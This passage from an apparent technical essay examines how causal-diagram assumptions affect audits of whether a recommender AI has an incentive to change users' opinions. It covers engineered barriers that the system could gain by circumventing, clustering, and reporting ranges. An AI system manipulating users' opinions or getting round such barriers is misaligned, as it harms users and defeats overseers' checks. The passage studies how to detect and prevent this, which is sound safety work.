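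The designs may still differ greatly in how much the system could gain by changing opinions, but the graphical tests don't measure this difference. An auditor who uses only the full diagram therefore can't give a developer a reason to prefer the safer design.

### Are any effects exactly zero?

An honestly drawn diagram may rule nothing out. Gelman (2010), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, argues that social science has almost no true zeros. If one thing could plausibly affect another, he expects the effect to be nonzero. He has no interest, for example, in testing whether social class affects people's votes only through party identification. When two social variables look unrelated after accounting for a third, he suspects that either the study's design made them so or the sample was too small to reveal a weak relationship.

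Gelman also objects to treating causal explanations as if only one could be true. One book he reviews describes three possible patterns of arrows among intelligence, beer drinking and social status, and proposes experiments to find the right one. He replies that an experiment showing that beer affects intelligence would not rule out that intelligence also affects beer drinking.

The argument is a serious problem for no-incentive results, which need an effect to be zero for every user. By Gelman's standard, an analyst should draw almost every arrow that ends in something a person thinks or does, including the one from posts to ratings that the recommender's analyst used their judgement to leave out.

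Gelman describes his position as a minority view among social scientists, and he allows exceptions. Random assignment can make two variables independent by design. A plausible scientific hypothesis may imply a zero, as in a study of extrasensory perception. And a person's decision should not depend on information they don't have.

### Barriers that engineers can build

Engineers can create two of these exceptions by using random draws and by restricting information. If a scoring program receives neither the user's later opinion nor anything that opinion affects, it computes the same score whatever the opinion is. The opinion's effect on the score is then exactly zero for every user, and Gelman's argument gives no reason to doubt it.

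This reply works only if the barrier is in the right place and blocks every route. No engineer can stop posts from affecting opinions, so the barrier has to go between opinions and the reward. Opinions affect ratings, clicks, reading times and complaints. Blocking the ratings alone isn't enough if the program also reads how long each user stayed on the site. The barrier also has to hold against a system that would gain by getting round it, and somebody has to check it again after each update.

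Timing can rule out arrows more firmly than access rules can. Suppose the platform finishes training the preference model before the system chooses a post, then computes the final score before the user reads the post. Predicted clicks now comes before later opinion, so no forward arrow can run from later opinion to the reward. Even a diagram with every permitted forward arrow then rules out an instrumental control incentive on later opinion, and also on the preference model, which now precedes the decision.

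This design requires that nobody revise the score afterwards, so the platform would have to give up its evening adjustment. As with the counterfactual oracle, training must also not reward the system for later scores, because those depend on opinions the system could change. The drawback is that the score can't reflect how the user actually responded.

### Weak assumptions and wide ranges

The same trade-off exists in causal inference. *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)* (Zeng, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Pearl's observation that added arrows "can impede, but never assist" the identification of causal effects in models that assume nothing about the form of those effects.

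The economist Charles Manski (2011) describes the trade-off more generally in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*. His law of decreasing credibility holds that the stronger the assumptions behind an inference, the less credible the inference is. Every missing arrow is an assumption, so adding arrows to a diagram makes its conclusions harder to dispute but less informative.

Manski recommends reporting a range when credible assumptions don't settle the answer. A worst-case bound comes from setting every unobserved outcome to its lowest possible value and then to its highest. Suppose we want to know how much switching everyone from a platform's general feed to its political one would raise the share of users with extreme opinions. 60% of users choose the political feed, and half of them end up with extreme opinions. The other 40% choose the general feed, and a fifth of them do.

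Nobody can observe what a user would have thought after the other feed. If everyone had used the political feed, the share would be at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and could be as high as 0.70 if everyone in the second group had become extreme. If everyone had used the general feed, the share would be between 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and 0.68. The effect is therefore between 0.30 − 0.68 = −0.38 and 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

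| Assumption | Effect of the political feed |
|---|---:|
| None about the unobserved outcomes | −0.38 to 0.62 |
| The political feed never prevents an extreme opinion | 0 to 0.62 |
| The two groups would respond alike to each feed | 0.30 |

For a yes-or-no outcome like this one, the range in the first row is always one unit wide and always includes zero, so without further assumptions the data can't show whether the feed makes users more extreme or less. But the range does exclude large effects in both directions. An incentive test gives only a yes or a no, so it can't give a partial result like this unless the analyst also limits how strong the arrows can be.

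### What missing and surplus arrows cost

Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, measured how much harm both kinds of error do in a different task, which was to estimate how much image corruptions such as blur and noise reduce the accuracy of image-recognition systems when several occur together. They created 10 random causal graphs, each with five kinds of corruption, and used them to generate altered photographs. Because they controlled this process, they could calculate each true effect and compare it with an estimate from the images.

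They then deleted or added up to one, two or four arrows in the graph behind the estimate. The table gives the average increase in error for three recognition systems. For comparison, the last column gives how often adding arrows would overturn the no-incentive result on later opinion in the recommender example. It covers every way to add that many of the 13 undrawn arrows to the basic diagram.

| Arrows changed | Extra audit error if missing (percentage points) | Extra audit error if added (percentage points) | Recommender result lost if added |
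|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.02–0.03 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.02–0.03 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.02–0.04 | 63% |

In the audits, four missing arrows increased error more than ten times as much as four surplus ones, although both increases were small compared with the average effect of about 5 points. Surplus arrows probably did so little harm because every relevant factor had been measured. A surplus arrow then usually leads to an unnecessary adjustment, which reduces precision only slightly with 50,000 images.

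The direction of this result carries over to instrumental control, but its size does not. A missing arrow can make a conclusion false, while a surplus one can only make it weaker. However, an audit estimate changes gradually as the graph gets worse, whereas a single surplus arrow can remove a no-incentive result completely. The audits therefore support drawing a doubtful arrow rather than omitting it without grounds, but they don't show that drawing it weakens the incentive analysis only slightly.

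Zeng and colleagues simplify large causal graphs by merging variables into groups. They prove that merging is equivalent to adding arrows in its effect on the independences a graph implies. The simplified graph stays valid but implies fewer independences. In experiments, they measured how much the confidence intervals for causal effects from simplified graphs overlapped with those from the originals. When there were half as many groups as variables, the overlap shrank as the original graphs grew.

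Zeng and colleagues also showed that an automated method can produce many surplus arrows. They asked GPT-4, by now an old language model, about every pair of variables in a graph of a cloud database with 12 variables and 23 arrows. It found 21 of the arrows, reversed one, missed one and added 33 surplus arrows. They then added five of the surplus arrows to the original graph and merged its variables into five groups. Checking two suspicious arrows between groups exposed three of the five, but the grouping hid the other two.

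That was one example, and the experiments did not test incentives. But merging variables has a similar effect on instrumental control. If an analyst merges later opinion, ratings and the preference model in the basic recommender diagram, there is an arrow from posts to the group and another from the group to predicted clicks. The merged diagram therefore admits an incentive on the group, although the basic diagram rules one out for each of the three variables. Merging can't hide an incentive that the original diagram admits, because any path through a member becomes a path through the group. In a large diagram, an analyst can therefore test groups first and look inside only those where the merged diagram admits an incentive.

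Tikka, Helske and Karvanen (2021), in *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams*, show that under certain conditions, the arrows inside a "transit cluster" don't affect whether researchers can identify a causal effect. In a transit cluster, all the variables that receive arrows from outside have the same outside causes, and all those that send arrows out have the same outside effects. If the cluster has both kinds of variable, each receiver must lead to a sender, and each sender must be reachable from a receiver.

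The inner arrows also don't matter for an instrumental control incentive on a variable outside such a cluster, because they can't change which outside variables influence each other. For example, if the preference model is a pipeline of ten programs, with all data entering at the first and all predictions leaving from the last, the analyst can treat it as one variable when testing for this incentive on later opinion. This would be unsafe if the evening adjustment entered halfway along, because the two entry points would then have different outside causes.

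### Reporting more than one diagram

Manski suggests that researchers resolve the conflict between strength and credibility by showing what follows from several sets of assumptions. An analyst can do the same for incentives by starting from the full diagram and adding one assumption at a time. The results for instrumental control in the recommender example are as follows.

| Assumption added | Arrows left in the diagram | Variables with a possible incentive |
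|---|---:|---|
| Time order only | 21 | Later opinion, ratings, preference model, predicted clicks |
| The nine absences with recorded grounds | 12 | The same four |
| b is absent | 11 | The same four |
| a1 is absent | 10 | Preference model, predicted clicks |
| c is absent | 9 | Predicted clicks |

A table like this can show only one order of assumptions. The analyst should put the most credible assumptions first and fix the order before running the tests. Otherwise the analyst could easily choose assumptions that give the desired answer, which Manski calls "conflating science and advocacy".

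A shorter option is to report results for the sparsest and fullest diagrams side by side. Where the two agree about an instrumental control incentive, every diagram between them agrees too. In both diagrams, the recommender has no such incentive on original opinion or the profile, and both admit one on predicted clicks, so these three verdicts don't depend on the doubtful arrows. The verdicts on later opinion, ratings and the preference model do. For these, the report should list the sets of doubtful arrows that would overturn each verdict, so that engineers know which arrows to check. For the other three incentives, comparing the two diagrams is enough only if no information links are in doubt.

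Side-by-side reporting also prevents what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", where analysts reach contradictory conclusions from different assumptions and each presents theirs as certain. For example, one consultant could use the sparse diagram to claim that the recommender has no incentive to change opinions, while another could use the full diagram to claim that it might. Reporting both results together lets readers see what the consultants disagree about.

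In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply this kind of reporting to AI systems. They ask what an observer can predict about a system's choices in a new situation. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model that nobody can inspect, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original environment.

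Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two internal models fit all the earlier observations equally well. Under one, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. Observers therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will prefer.

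The second treatment's advantage, as the AI sees it, could in principle be anywhere from −1 to 1, but the observations limit it to between −0.4 and 0.8. If the AI's beliefs about its original environment may be slightly wrong, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. An assumption about which variables share hidden causes narrows the −0.4 to 0.8 range. But if the observers know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the range is the full −1 to 1 regardless of the earlier data.

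That last case resembles a diagram with every arrow drawn, because the assumptions in both are too weak to exclude anything of interest. The ranges concern a system's choices and come from data on its behaviour, so Bellot and colleagues' formulas don't apply directly to incentive tests, but their way of reporting does. It lets a reader see what each assumption contributes, even when the result leaves the main question open.

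### A false all-clear or a false alarm

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, discusses the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. In one of his examples, a doctor must choose between monitoring a patient, which may let an illness develop, and treating them aggressively, which may cause side effects. The choice depends on how large those harms are, so knowing that both exist isn't enough.

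A false all-clear on the recommender could leave users exposed to manipulation and lead the engineers to stop looking for the problem. A false alarm could delay a useful product or lead to an unnecessary redesign. Frequent false alarms also make later warnings less credible, and managers will soon stop reading the flags if every report flags every variable after the decision.

Let $q$ be the probability that the true diagram admits the incentive, $H$ the average cost of clearing the system when it does, and $F$ the cost of flagging the system when it doesn't. Clearing it has an expected cost of $qH$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-q)F$. Clearing is the better choice if

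$$\frac{H}{F} < \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With the illustrative probabilities for the recommender, $q$ is 0.145 if the doubts are independent, so the platform should clear the system only if a false all-clear costs less than about six times as much as a false alarm. Depending on how the doubts are related, $q$ could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, which puts the break-even ratio between 19 and 3. Below 3, clearing the system is the better choice however the doubts are related, and above 19, flagging it is. Between those figures, the engineers should check another arrow if they can do so cheaply. (In estimating $H$, the platform should allow for the chance that the diagram admits the incentive but the actual system doesn't have it.)

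The full diagram alone is enough for early screening, when a flag leads only to a few questions and missing an incentive could be very harmful. It also suits an outside auditor who can't confirm that any arrow is absent. Engineers who can inspect the system need the conditional result and its overturning sets, because they can't tell where to start from a list of everything that might be wrong. For a regulator comparing two designs, it is more useful to see the sparse and full results side by side, with the evidence for each absent arrow.

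Some readers will want a plain yes or no. Manski recalls an econometrician telling him in 1988 that "The client needs a point", meaning a single figure, not a range. He replies that most people make sensible probabilistic predictions when asked, and he sees no reason to expect less of policy makers. He also describes how the US Congressional Budget Office, under an official procedure that demands one number, predicted in March 2010 that health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. In the same letter it gave a broad range for the following decade, although many of the uncertainties could have arisen soon after the legislation passed.

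A release form with a single box for "incentive ruled out" would encourage the same false precision. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) concludes that such certainty has appeal in limited contexts at most. A plain verdict is appropriate when every diagram the analyst considers plausible gives the same answer. The recommender meets that condition for original opinion. It would also meet it for later opinion if the platform fixed each score before the user read the post and gave the system no credit for later scores.
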